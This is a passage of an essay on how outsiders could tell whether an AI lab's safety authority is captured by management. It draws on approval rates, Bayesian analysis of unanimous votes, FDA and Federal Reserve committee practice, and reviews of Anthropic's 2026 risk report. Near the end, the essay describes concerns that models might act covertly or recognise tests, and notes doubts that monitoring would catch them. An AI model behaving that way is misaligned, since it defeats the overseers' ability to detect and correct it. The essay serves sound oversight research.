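The changes come from contact between the court's legal staff and government lawyers, who may meet two or three times a week, according to the court's 2013 disclosures, cited by Larry Abramson in *FISA Court*. Frequent meetings could mean close scrutiny, or they could make the court more willing to approve in the end, after some edits. Kwak's account of cultural capture gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. Lin suspects a more ordinary explanation, that government lawyers want the court staff's comments on drafts because too many refusals would look bad in their performance reviews.

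An observer of a lab's safety authority would have to sort the changes to submissions by what they did. After the authority's questions, a team might reword its risk summary, run another test, strengthen a filter or restrict the release to fewer customers. Rewording takes almost no effort, while restricting a release may lose the lab a great deal of revenue. A captured authority could request many reworded summaries without annoying management, and a single percentage for "submissions changed" would make it look as active as an independent one.

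### Twenty-four approvals out of 24

Approval rates still contain some information, and it is possible to calculate roughly how much. Suppose a captured authority approves 99% of submissions and an honest one approves 95%. If each decision is independent of the others, the probability of 24 approvals in a row is the approval rate raised to the 24th power:

- captured: 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79
- honest: 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

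The likelihood ratio is 0.79/0.29, or about 2.7. An observer who put the probability of capture at 20% started with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of about 0.68, which is a probability of 0.68/1.68, or about 40%. She has good reason to look more closely, but she should still think the authority is more likely independent than captured.

The result depends heavily on the honest rate, and 95% was only a guess. The table keeps the captured rate at 99% and varies the honest rate.

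| Honest authority's approval rate | Its chance of approving 24 out of 24 | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after starting at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.5% | 166 | 98% |
| 90% | 8% | 9.8 | 71% |
| 95% | 29% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 98% | 62% | 1.3 | 24% |
| 99.97% | 99% | 0.8 | 17% |

The last row uses the surveillance court's rate. If honest authorities refuse that rarely, a run with no refusals is slightly more likely from an honest authority than from a captured one, so it should make the observer less suspicious.

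Data from older institutions don't much narrow the range of plausible approval rates for an honest authority. Besides the warrant courts, Clarke looked at requests to re-examine patents and one-sided requests for domestic abuse restraining orders in Connecticut. US officials approved 92% of the patent requests, and judges approved 90% of the restraining orders. The lower rate for restraining orders fits the selection argument, since most people who ask for one are presumably doing so for the first time and can't predict how the judge will rule. A lab's teams would have more experience than these applicants but much less than an intelligence agency. If an honest authority's approval rate could be anywhere between 90% and 99.97%, the same 24 approvals could raise a 20% suspicion of capture to 71% or lower it to 17%.

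An observer who doesn't know the honest rate can average over the possibilities. If she thinks 90%, 95% and 99% are equally likely, an honest authority's chance of a clean run is the average of 8%, 29% and 79%, or about 39%. The likelihood ratio drops to 2.0, and her suspicion rises to 34%. That is a smaller rise than when she assumed 95%, because an honest authority that receives very good submissions would produce a clean run almost as often as a captured one.

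A refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval. With the original rates, each approval multiplies the odds of capture by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. One refusal therefore cancels about 39 approvals, or nearly five years of this authority's decisions. Had it refused one submission and approved 23, the observer's suspicion would have fallen from 20% to 11%. A captured authority that understood this would have a strong incentive to refuse a submission for show.

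The assumption that decisions are independent is also doubtful. An honest authority might refuse several submissions in its first year, while teams are learning what it requires, and none in the next two. Refusals might decline in the same way if management was gradually gaining control, much as Olney predicted that the railroads' regulator would become more lenient over time. A yearly count of refusals would at least let outsiders see the decline, though they would need other evidence to explain it.

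### Cases missing from the count

The calculation assumes that the count includes every proposal and that every decision is reported correctly. The surveillance court's count leaves some proposals out. Walton told the senators that agencies withhold some applications entirely, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. These are effectively refusals. Suppose the joint lab's teams had brought 30 proposals to the authority's staff and dropped six after a discouraging reply. The authority would have let through only 80% of the proposals, but the lab could truthfully publish 24 approvals out of 24, so withdrawals can make an independent authority look captured.

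A lack of submissions is harder to interpret. A team might abandon a dangerous model because it knows the authority would refuse it, which is perhaps the most useful effect an authority can have. Or management might go ahead with a model without asking the authority.

OpenAI's history includes allegations of skipped reviews and of a false report of approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey about the events that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023. By this account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the company's joint safety board with Microsoft, which reviewed new models and features, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India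 without the safety board's approval, and Altman had not told the directors about the test.

A separate dispute concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *OpenAI #12*, which discusses Hagey's reporting, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted the model from the safety board's review. The head lawyer denied saying so. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that Murati gave a similar account under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review but, according to Piedmont Exedra, put this to an expert witness as something still to be proved. The jury decided for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened. Toner and Murati had both come into conflict with Altman, so their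 side of the story calls for some caution. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, calls the decision to skip the review "not crazy" and objects mainly to the alleged lie about what the lawyer had said.

If the GPT-4 account is accurate, anyone who relied on Altman's report would have counted three approvals out of three when the safety board had approved only one. The safety board may have refused the other two enhancements or not finished reviewing them, but either way the report made it look more compliant than it was. An observer who saw only the three approvals might have suspected that the safety board was captured, when the problem was what management told the directors. Management has less need to capture an authority that it can bypass or whose decisions it can misreport.

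Outsiders can compare the models a lab has released with the approvals its authority has published. The lab would need to explain any model without an approval, but the comparison won't reveal a secret training run or a trial in one country inside another company's product. To show which proposals were withdrawn, the authority could number every proposal when a team first raises it and later publish the outcome of each.

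OpenAI doesn't publish even a count of its Safety and Security Committee's approvals and halts. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

This refusal to answer is almost no evidence about the committee itself, because a chair who took confidentiality seriously would refuse whether the committee had halted five releases or none. The chair's failure to mention a halt is also weak grounds for an accusation, though one might expect a chair with a halt to boast of to find some way of mentioning it. The secrecy is easier to criticise. The surveillance court deals with espionage and still reports to Congress each year how many requests it received and denied. OpenAI could likewise publish the number of halts without describing any model. Its best excuse is that it releases few major models, so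 outsiders might guess which one the committee had held up. It could reduce that problem by publishing the figure a year or two late.

Nor can outsiders credit the committee with the training pause of August 2026, since OpenAI has not said who ordered it.

### Counting changes instead of halts

Even a complete count of halts would be ambiguous. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into organisations that run hazardous technology with unusually few accidents. If supervisors in such an organisation intervene often, they may be vigilant, or the people doing the earlier work may be careless. Similarly, a safety authority that halted six of 24 submissions might be strict, or its lab's teams might keep submitting unsafe models. The reason for each halt is therefore more informative than the total.

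Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI labs to publish how many decisions were recorded, challenged, changed after a challenge, and halted, and how long the checking took. They consider the number changed after a challenge the most telling, but they think halts matter too, because a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". A lab that has never stopped anything should either test the power in front of independent observers or admit that it hasn't tested it.

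Approval and halt rates should rest on records that staff write before anyone acts on a decision. The challenge to each decision should come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome, and the record should show whether the person in charge accepted, overrode or ignored it. If staff log the objection afterwards, the record shows that somebody objected but not that the objection could have made a difference. The record should also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Including these would also enlarge the sample, because a lab that makes 24 release and training decisions in three years may make hundreds of these smaller ones.

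This is a better measure than the approval rate, because it can show the effect of the authority's questions at the stage where most of the work happens. But it is nearly the same kind of figure as the surveillance court's 24.4%, and the same doubts apply. Selection is also a problem here, in a new form. Once teams learn what the authority asks for, they will make those changes before they submit, and the number will fall even if the authority is as strict as ever.

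An observer would learn more from which challenges the lab resisted and what it gave up to make the changes. Either a captured or an independent authority could easily get a team to rewrite a summary, but a captured one would be much less likely to delay the lab's most important model for six weeks while a competitor released its own.

A supervisor may also keep putting off its most drastic interventions. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Until then, a count of the decisions that Credit Suisse changed under pressure from FINMA might have looked respectable.

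## Unanimous votes and recorded dissent

A count of approvals doesn't show how many of the authority's nine members voted for each one, but published votes would. Suppose the joint lab begins to publish votes and the first result is 9–0. Some readers would be reassured, because nine experts are unlikely to make the same mistake. Others would wonder why nobody had a doubt. Which reaction is right depends mostly on how likely honest members would have been to disagree about that submission.

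### When agreement stops being reassuring

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how unanimous evidence can become less convincing as it accumulates. One of its examples is the police line-up, in which a witness looks at a suspect among several other people and picks out the culprit if she thinks he is there. In the experiment that supplied the error rates, 48% of witnesses missed the culprit when he was present. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody anyway, so in a line-up of six about 13% would pick an innocent suspect.

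Gunn and colleagues then assume that 1% of line-ups have a hidden flaw that steers every witness towards the suspect. For example, he may be the only person who fits the description, or the police may hint that he is the one to pick. In these line-ups, 90% of witnesses pick him, whether or not he is guilty.

If the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before any witness looks at him, the first three matching witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. It then falls as more witnesses agree, and never reaches 95%. The probability is about 59% after ten unanimous witnesses and about 52% after thirteen.

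Unanimous identification can be a sign of a biased line-up, because honest witnesses make mistakes. Ten witnesses would all pick out a guilty man in about one in 700 fair line-ups, but in about a third of biased ones. Although biased line-ups are rare, bias is the more likely explanation when all ten agree, and witnesses in a biased line-up would pick an innocent man just as readily.

Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. According to a passage in the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. The reason given there is that sentencing had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Presumably a unanimous court had nobody left who would look for them. This is a separate reason to want a dissenter on a safety authority, since an unconvinced member gives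 the others an objection to answer.

### Nine votes to none

The same reasoning applies to the nine-member authority, using invented figures. Before the vote, an observer thinks the AI system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. An independent member approves a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and the members decide separately. There is a 5% chance that the authority is captured, in which case each member approves with probability 0.98 regardless of the evidence.

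A 9–0 vote can come about in three ways:

- independent authority, safe system: 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.1840
- independent authority, unsafe system: 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00001
- captured authority, either system: 0.05 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.0417

These add up to 0.2257, so the probability of capture is 0.0417/0.2257, or about 18%. The system is safe in all of the first case and half of the last, so the probability of safety is (0.1840 + 0.0208)/0.2257, or about 91%. If the observer had ruled out capture from the start, the same vote would have made her more than 99.99% sure that the system was safe.

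For an 8–1 vote, any of the nine members could be the dissenter, so each term gains a factor of nine. The term for the captured case, for instance, becomes 0.05 × 9 × 0.98⁸ × 0.02, or about 0.0077. The table gives the results for every vote that would pass under majority rule.

| Vote | Probability that the system is safe | Probability of capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9–0 | 91% | 18% |
| 8–1 | 98% | 4% |
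| 7–2 | 97% | 0.7% |
| 6–3 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 5–4 | 9% | under 0.1% |

With these figures, an independent authority looking at a safe system is as likely to vote 8–1 as 9–0, while a captured authority is more than five times as likely to vote 9–0 as 8–1. An 8–1 approval is therefore more trustworthy than a 9–0 approval, even though one fewer expert supports it. But the single dissent only lowers the probability of capture from 5% to 4%. Most of the gap between the first two rows arises because a unanimous vote raises that probability.

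Additional dissents soon stop making an approval more credible. A 5–4 vote to approve a system is strong evidence that nobody controls the authority, but it also counts heavily against the system's safety, because honest members rarely split that evenly over a safe one. An observer therefore has to judge the authority separately from what it approved.

The result depends on how hard the case is. If each honest member would approve a safe system with probability 0.99, a 9–0 vote raises an observer's suspicion of capture only to 9%. If the evidence is unclear enough that this probability falls to 0.7, the same vote raises it to 68%. An observer should therefore worry most about unanimity on the submissions that outside experts found difficult. The result also depends on her initial suspicion. If she starts at the 20% used in earlier examples, a 9–0 vote raises her suspicion to 52% under the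 original figures.

### The independence assumption

Suppose that all 24 approvals were 9–0. Even if every system was safe, the calculation gives an independent authority less than one chance in seven billion of producing that record, and a captured one about one chance in 80. By this calculation, an observer should be practically certain of capture. That conclusion is absurd, because plenty of honest committees agree for years.

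The problem is the assumption that members decide separately. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this objection to the line-up result in a blog post also titled *Too good to be true*. He suspected that the conclusion depended heavily on independence, found no data on real line-ups in the paper, and was disturbed that people so readily applied the mathematics to real situations. Some of his readers defended the paper, but one pointed out that witnesses can agree for a harmless reason. If one suspect is blond and the other dark-haired, a hundred witnesses may all name the blond one because they all saw his hair.

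Gelman is right about the most important number, the 1% rate of biased line-ups, which Gunn and colleagues assumed. They took the witnesses' error rates from an experiment with simulated crimes. They concede that the Sanhedrin's judges talked to each other, so the exact shape of the curves is unlikely to be right.

Members of a safety authority are even less independent than witnesses, because they read the same reports and spend days discussing them. Suppose an honest authority therefore approves a safe system unanimously 80% of the time and an unsafe one unanimously 5% of the time. A 9–0 vote then raises the probability of capture from 5% to only 9%, compared with 18% under the original figures, and leaves the probability of safety at about 90%. The vote is still a warning, but a weaker one. A run of 24 unanimous votes no longer makes capture nearly certain, because an honest authority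 whose members usually agree would often produce long unanimous runs.

Dependence between members' judgments also makes unanimity weaker evidence that a system is safe. If all nine members rely on one report from the lab's staff, an error in it may mislead them all, so the ninth approval adds almost no evidence to the first. The calculation can't distinguish this from capture, because in both cases the members would approve an unsafe system.

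### The FDA changes how it votes

Real committees show how much unanimity can depend on procedure. The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, members voted aloud one at a time, each explaining her vote before the next member voted. From August 2007, all members voted at the same time, at first often by raising their hands and later with electronic buttons, and explained their votes afterwards.

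*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) traces the change to suspicion of the drug industry. In February 2005 a committee voted narrowly in favour of two controversial painkillers, Bextra and Vioxx, and ten of its 32 members turned out to have financial ties to drug companies. The agency's stated worry, though, was that early votes would build momentum and sway later voters, perhaps without their noticing.

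In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou studied the effects of the change in procedure, using 1,091 votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous under the old procedure and about 26% under the new one. After adjusting for differences in the products, the questions and the members, they estimate a smaller fall, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

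One explanation is herding, or voting with earlier voters against one's own assessment. Herding is hard to measure because members who vote alike may have read the same evidence. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) separates herding from shared evidence with a statistical model of 10,466 individual votes. In the model, each member forms a private impression of the drug. Some members vote on that impression alone, and others also consider the votes they have just heard. Newham and Midjord used the simultaneous votes, in which the experts had nobody to follow, as a baseline to estimate how far the sequential votes departed from it.

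By one estimate, about half the members were willing to herd, meaning they would vote against their own impression if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of sequential votes were herded, because the earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own view. Temporary members were more willing to herd than regular members (55% compared with 38%).

A few herded votes can produce a lot of unanimity, because often only one or two people need to give way. In one of Newham and Midjord's simulations, members who voted simultaneously were unanimous 9% of the time. When the same members voted in sequence, 8.9% of votes were herded and unanimity rose to 25%. At the meeting on Vioxx in 1999, the member who had to vote first on a difficult question said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one". The member had good reason to be nervous, because the first vote could sway later voters and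 so carry far more weight than one vote in nine.

Chan and Markou doubt that herding is the full explanation. Members knew before a meeting whether they would hear other members' votes before casting their own. If so, they could stay quiet during the discussion and learn from the votes. Otherwise, they had to use the discussion to find out what their colleagues knew.

The transcripts fit this account. After the change, speaking time was more even, and the share of questions that named another member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Discussions also ranged more widely, judging by how much the words varied in meaning. This wider discussion accounts statistically for about half of the fall in unanimity. The estimate for the rest is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or to rule out herding, so the two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Some late voters probably followed the early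 ones, and some members would have raised a doubt if the procedure had given them more reason to talk.

The recommendations may also have improved. Of the new drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, companies or regulators later withdrew 6 of the 70 considered under the old procedure and 5 of the 145 considered under the new one, for safety or effectiveness reasons. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious warning, the share that later received it fell from 33% to 9%. Problems with the newer drugs had had less time to emerge, and when Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new warnings remained statistically significant. Every committee changed procedure at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period.

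### Herding and capture

A member who herds wants the right answer and thinks her colleagues may know something she doesn't, so she would follow a run of refusals as readily as a run of approvals. A captured member favours one side. The difference could show up in the voting record, because herding produces unanimous refusals as well as unanimous approvals, whereas capture by management should produce mostly approvals. In Newham and Midjord's data, 66% of votes were favourable before the voting procedure changed and 61% afterwards. That drop is small compared with the fall in unanimity, so the old procedure seems to have exaggerated agreement in general more than it helped drug companies.

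*Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* found little significant evidence that members of these committees voted in line with their financial interests, and stronger signs that their expertise and links to advocacy groups affected their votes, in either direction. An observer who took the unanimous votes as proof of industry control would probably have been wrong about most of them.

But a captor can exploit herding. If a lab's authority votes in sequence and management decides who votes first, management may need to win over only one or two members for the others to follow. On the FDA's committees, the voting order followed a seating plan drawn up by the chair and the committee's executive secretary. Newham and Midjord found no link between a member's place in the order and characteristics such as education, so there is no sign that anyone manipulated the order. A lab's authority could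 prevent such manipulation by drawing the order at random or voting simultaneously.

Seating may affect votes even when members vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined divided votes on one heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everybody voted at once. Simple herding would predict the opposite, with late speakers joining the majority. The study covers a single panel and leaves out unanimous votes, so it is weak evidence about committees in general, but it is a reason to record the speaking order.

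A change of voting procedure also gives outsiders a test. If dissents begin to appear when an authority moves from sequential to simultaneous votes, some of the earlier unanimity probably came from herding or thin discussion. The votes should hardly change if members genuinely agreed, or if the authority was captured and its members had already decided to approve whatever the evidence showed.

Secret ballots free voters from outside pressure but have no effect on voters who already share the outsider's interest. Urfalino and Costa, who draw on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, call the first problem dependence and the second collusion. A dependent voter would like to vote one way, but somebody who can reward or punish her wants her to vote the other way. A colluding voter might share the outsider's interest because she owns shares in the company.

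On a joint lab's safety authority, a member who feared losing her seat would be dependent, while a nominee who shared her government's ambitions for the AI system would be closer to colluding. If members began to dissent when the authority adopted secret ballots, fear would be a likely reason they had not dissented before.

The FDA dismissed secret ballots because it wanted the public to know which expert held each opinion. Urfalino and Costa add that secrecy would often fail in practice, because about half the votes in the samples they discuss were unanimous, and a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted. They also think most of this unanimity reflected real agreement, since close votes were rare and large majorities common even when the committee divided.

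### Disagreement that never reaches the vote

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has left an unusually full record of what its members said before they voted. Nineteen officials take part and twelve vote at each meeting. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) examines the transcripts from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. Greenspan would propose an interest rate, and the others would respond before the committee voted.

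Meade found that 11.8% of voters disagreed with Greenspan's proposed rate during the discussion, while dissent in the official votes was 7.5%. That amounts to about 86 spoken objections and 55 dissents. Meade had first reported 28% disagreement in the discussion, but published the revised figure after two other economists alerted her to an error. The paper's abstract still gives the figure as around 30%.

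This is still a sizeable gap, and it may understate how often members voted yes despite an objection. The official vote also covered the committee's "bias", which signalled the direction it expected to move rates next, and 19.1% of voters disagreed with Greenspan about the bias. Officials without a vote objected to the proposed rate more often than voters did, at 19.3%. Having a vote may have made people more cautious, but the two groups also differed in other ways, because only regional bank presidents ever go without one.

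Meade offers several reasons why a member might object and then vote in favour. The disagreement may be too small to be worth a formal dissent. Members may think frequent dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve, or that they owe support to the chair, who has to defend the decision before Congress. They may also accept that they have lost this decision and speak up to influence the next one. None of these reasons involves capture, and all of them could apply to a lab's safety authority.

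Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, used the transcripts of 268 earlier meetings, from 1966 to 1990, to record which interest rate each participant wanted. The participants often disagreed, even though they all had the same staff forecasts. Yet a member whose preferred change differed from the committee's by a full percentage point, a very large disagreement in this setting, was only about six percentage points more likely to dissent.

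Who was chair mattered about as much or more. Members were about 12 points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin, and about 5 points more likely under Paul Volcker or Greenspan. A drop in dissents on a safety authority might therefore reflect a new chair who dislikes them, which outsiders could check by comparing dissent before and after the change. Howes and colleagues suggest in *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) that the pressures against dissent may also weaken when a chair is about to leave. If several members of an authority began dissenting in the chair's last months, an observer would have reason to doubt that the earlier lack of dissent reflected genuine agreement.

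The same transcripts also show that members who dissented had less influence on the committee's later decisions. Howes and colleagues interpret this as punishment for breaking ranks. A member with unusual opinions might both dissent and lose arguments more often, so the pattern alone doesn't prove punishment. But a member who expects dissent to reduce her influence has an honest reason to stay silent. She may let a doubtful release through so that the others will listen when a really dangerous one comes along. An outsider would see nine votes in favour but not her reason for joining them.

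Private and public votes can differ widely. Meade cites research by Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found a dissent rate of 40% in the justices' private conference votes and 9% in their published decisions. Some justices may have been persuaded after the conference, and others may have kept quiet to protect the Court's authority. The two rates don't show how much of the drop came from each.

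A safety authority could narrow this gap in its own record by asking members for a private provisional vote before discussion begins and publishing the totals a year or two later. If the provisional vote was 5–4 and the final vote 9–0, an observer would know that four members had changed their votes, and could look for a test result or stronger safeguard that explained the change.

### What publicity does to debate

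Publishing everything the members say seems a more direct solution. The Federal Reserve's committee became an accidental test of this. Staff had recorded its meetings for years to write minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Greenspan revealed that transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts of past and future meetings after five years. Researchers could then compare what members said before and after they learned their words would be published.

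In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposals after 1993, even after allowing for economic conditions. They also found that members were less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favour. Members' formal votes did not change, which makes sense because the committee had always published them.

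That last result could easily mislead an observer, because a committee whose members vote as they speak looks more sincere than one whose members complain and then give in. On this committee, words and votes matched more often partly because members had stopped voicing their objections. Members can also have the real argument in a conversation before the meeting, where there is no transcript.

A comparison of averages before and after 1993 may also reflect other changes in economic conditions and ideas during the 1990s. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compares less experienced members with more experienced ones. Publicity should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to build.

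They found that it did, with both good and bad effects. In the first part of the meeting, where members reviewed the economy, newer members covered more topics and quoted more figures, as if they had prepared harder. In the second part, where the committee chose a policy, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. The committee's debates also became more scripted overall. Yet after 1993 newer members had more influence on the topics their colleagues, especially Greenspan, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as great as the harm from conformity.

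A lab's safety authority would have even more reason to keep its discussions private at first, because its members have to discuss safeguard weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. But it could publish the vote, the number of objections raised in discussion, and any reasons for dissent with dangerous details removed, without publishing every tentative remark.

### A minority that lets the decision stand

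Suppose two of the nine members vote against releasing an AI system, publish their reasons, accept that they lost, and stay on the authority. In the worked example above, a 7–2 vote gave a higher probability of safety than a unanimous one, though some readers will conclude from the dissent that the release is unsafe.

The dissenters' conduct provides information that the vote count doesn't. They have read the confidential evidence and have a strong motive to complain about how the majority handled it. If they say that their colleagues heard them out and weighed the objection fairly, that is stronger evidence than the same assurance from the chair, who would be expected to give it. Outsiders can also learn from their published reasons which weakness to look for once the system is in use. Readers of the 1956 report on radiation lacked this information because the geneticists involved hid how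 sharply they disagreed about safe doses.

Recorded dissent is the strongest evidence of independence when it concerns something the lab cares about and names the evidence that would have changed the dissenter's vote. An objection to the wording of a summary is little better than no dissent, and a captor might arrange one for show. If management doesn't reappoint dissenters when their terms end, or the authority stops acting on their requests, the remaining members will conclude that dissent is penalized, and later unanimous votes will be weaker evidence of genuine agreement.

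Dissenters may accept defeat for bad reasons. A member who fears losing her seat could object once to ease her conscience, then assure everyone that the process was fair. Outside observers can trust that assurance more if she serves a fixed term that management can't shorten or renew.

### Innocent reasons for having no dissent

Many submissions will be easy to judge. If a small update to an existing system passes every test by a wide margin, each honest member might approve it with probability 0.99, and all nine would approve it about 91% of the time. A captured authority whose members each approve with probability 0.98 would be unanimous only 83% of the time. Unanimity about a plainly safe system is therefore very slight evidence against capture. An honest authority that handles mostly routine updates could go for years without a dissent.

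Members may also settle their disputes before they vote. The surveillance court's judges raise their doubts while the government can still change an application. A safety authority could do the same, voting on a submission only once every member is satisfied. Every vote would then be unanimous, and the evidence of independence would be in the members' earlier requests and the team's responses to them. Members can also come to agree because they learn something from the discussion. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), another study of the FDA's advisers, found that deliberation made their decisions significantly more accurate. A member who changes her vote after a colleague explains a test result isn't herding if the explanation changed her own assessment.

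Finally, some institutions expect their members to speak with one voice. Customs differ even between bodies that do the same job. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee dissented in about 17% of their votes in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the rate that Meade found at the Federal Reserve, but this difference is no reason to think that an outside interest had captured the Federal Reserve. A safety authority might adopt such a custom because it fears that developers would use any published disagreement to argue that its standards are arbitrary. If its rules required members to support the majority in public, it would announce every decision as unanimous, so a unanimous result should make an observer neither more nor less suspicious of capture.

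## Published reasons and changes to the standard

When an authority announces every decision as unanimous, an observer has to look for signs of independence in the published reasons. A vote shows only that a member was willing to approve. When she explains her vote, she makes claims that may conflict with the test results or with what she writes about the next model. She can also state what would have made her refuse, which separates genuine agreement from captured assent.

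Anyone can write reasons after a decision, as management did for the captured authority in the earlier example of two identical records. Length and polish are therefore weak evidence of genuine agreement. An observer needs to look for features that a captured authority would find hard to fake.

### Checks on the reasons

A good way to start the published reasons is to state what evidence would have led the authority to refuse. An outsider who later obtains the test results can check a statement such as "We would have refused if more than five of 100 expert attempts had succeeded", but not "The safeguards are adequate", which fits any result.

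AI companies seldom commit themselves this far. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they define how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders can verify, and none reached 25%. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) called companies' claims about the danger of humans losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims, but was writing in a personal capacity.

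Members can also state a refusal condition that commits them to nothing. After seeing safeguards block 97 of 100 attempts, they can say they would have refused at 60. The statement is more informative if they wrote it before the results came in, and if the condition is close to the actual result. A member who says she would have refused at 94 has told outsiders roughly where her limit is.

The reasons should also answer the strongest objection to the decision. In the section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), Anthropic lists several ways its own argument could fail. A hostile critic would raise much the same points: its models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognise tests more often than expected.

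But raising an objection is easier than answering it, so an observer should look for what followed, such as another test, a narrower release or an argument that the weakness doesn't matter in this case. She should also ask outside experts to write down their strongest objection before they read the authority's reasons. Otherwise the authority can choose objections that it knows how to answer.

An observer can also check whether the authority treats like cases alike. Suppose it sends back a model in March because the safeguards blocked only 91 of 100 attacks. In September it approves a different model with the same score, saying that hospitals need it. If hospitals would have found the March model just as useful, their needs don't explain the difference. Twenty-four published decisions give an observer 276 pairs to compare, though few pairs will be similar enough to be informative. The members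 may know of a difference they can't publish, perhaps that the attacks that succeeded in March were more dangerous. They could usually say so without describing the attacks.

Members who think for themselves tend to add analysis that the applicant did not supply, such as a recalculated estimate, a different interpretation of a test or a weakness that the team missed. An observer who has both the submission and the reasons can look for these additions by comparing the two texts with software that marks shared passages.

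Which passages the authority's published reasons share with the applicant's submission matters more than the overall percentage of shared text, which can be misleading. Both may use the same template, and copying a description of a test is safer than paraphrasing it and risking a mistake. If 60% of the text matches but all of it describes how the tests worked, the authority's members may have done their own thinking in the other 40%. But the applicant wrote the judgment if the shared text includes the paragraph explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

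Even in that case, the members may have read the paragraph, checked it and agreed with it. They could remove the doubt by putting the borrowed text in quotation marks and noting what they did to check it. A low percentage of borrowed text doesn't show that the members reached their own view either, because management could write the submission and then draft the reasons in different words.

### The same conclusion on other grounds

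A review of Anthropic's August report shows how much a reader can learn from a second opinion on the report's reasoning, even one that supports its conclusion.

Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would cause little expected harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have escaped its notice. It also argued that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining misalignment. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

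In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

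That last doubt is close to the counterfactual test for captured assent. If the methods can't detect a higher risk, Anthropic might have reached the same rating with a more dangerous model. The science of detecting misalignment is young, and an honest company could have the same difficulty, so this doesn't imply that anyone wanted a false answer. But an authority that relied on such a report would be approving models on evidence that might look the same if the models were more dangerous.

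The grounds for a conclusion also determine how long it holds. An argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm weakens with each more capable successor. An argument from good safeguards or successful alignment training is more likely to apply to the next model. Two reviewers could therefore both rate the current risk "low" but disagree about what the lab should do with later models.

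The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the full public version could therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

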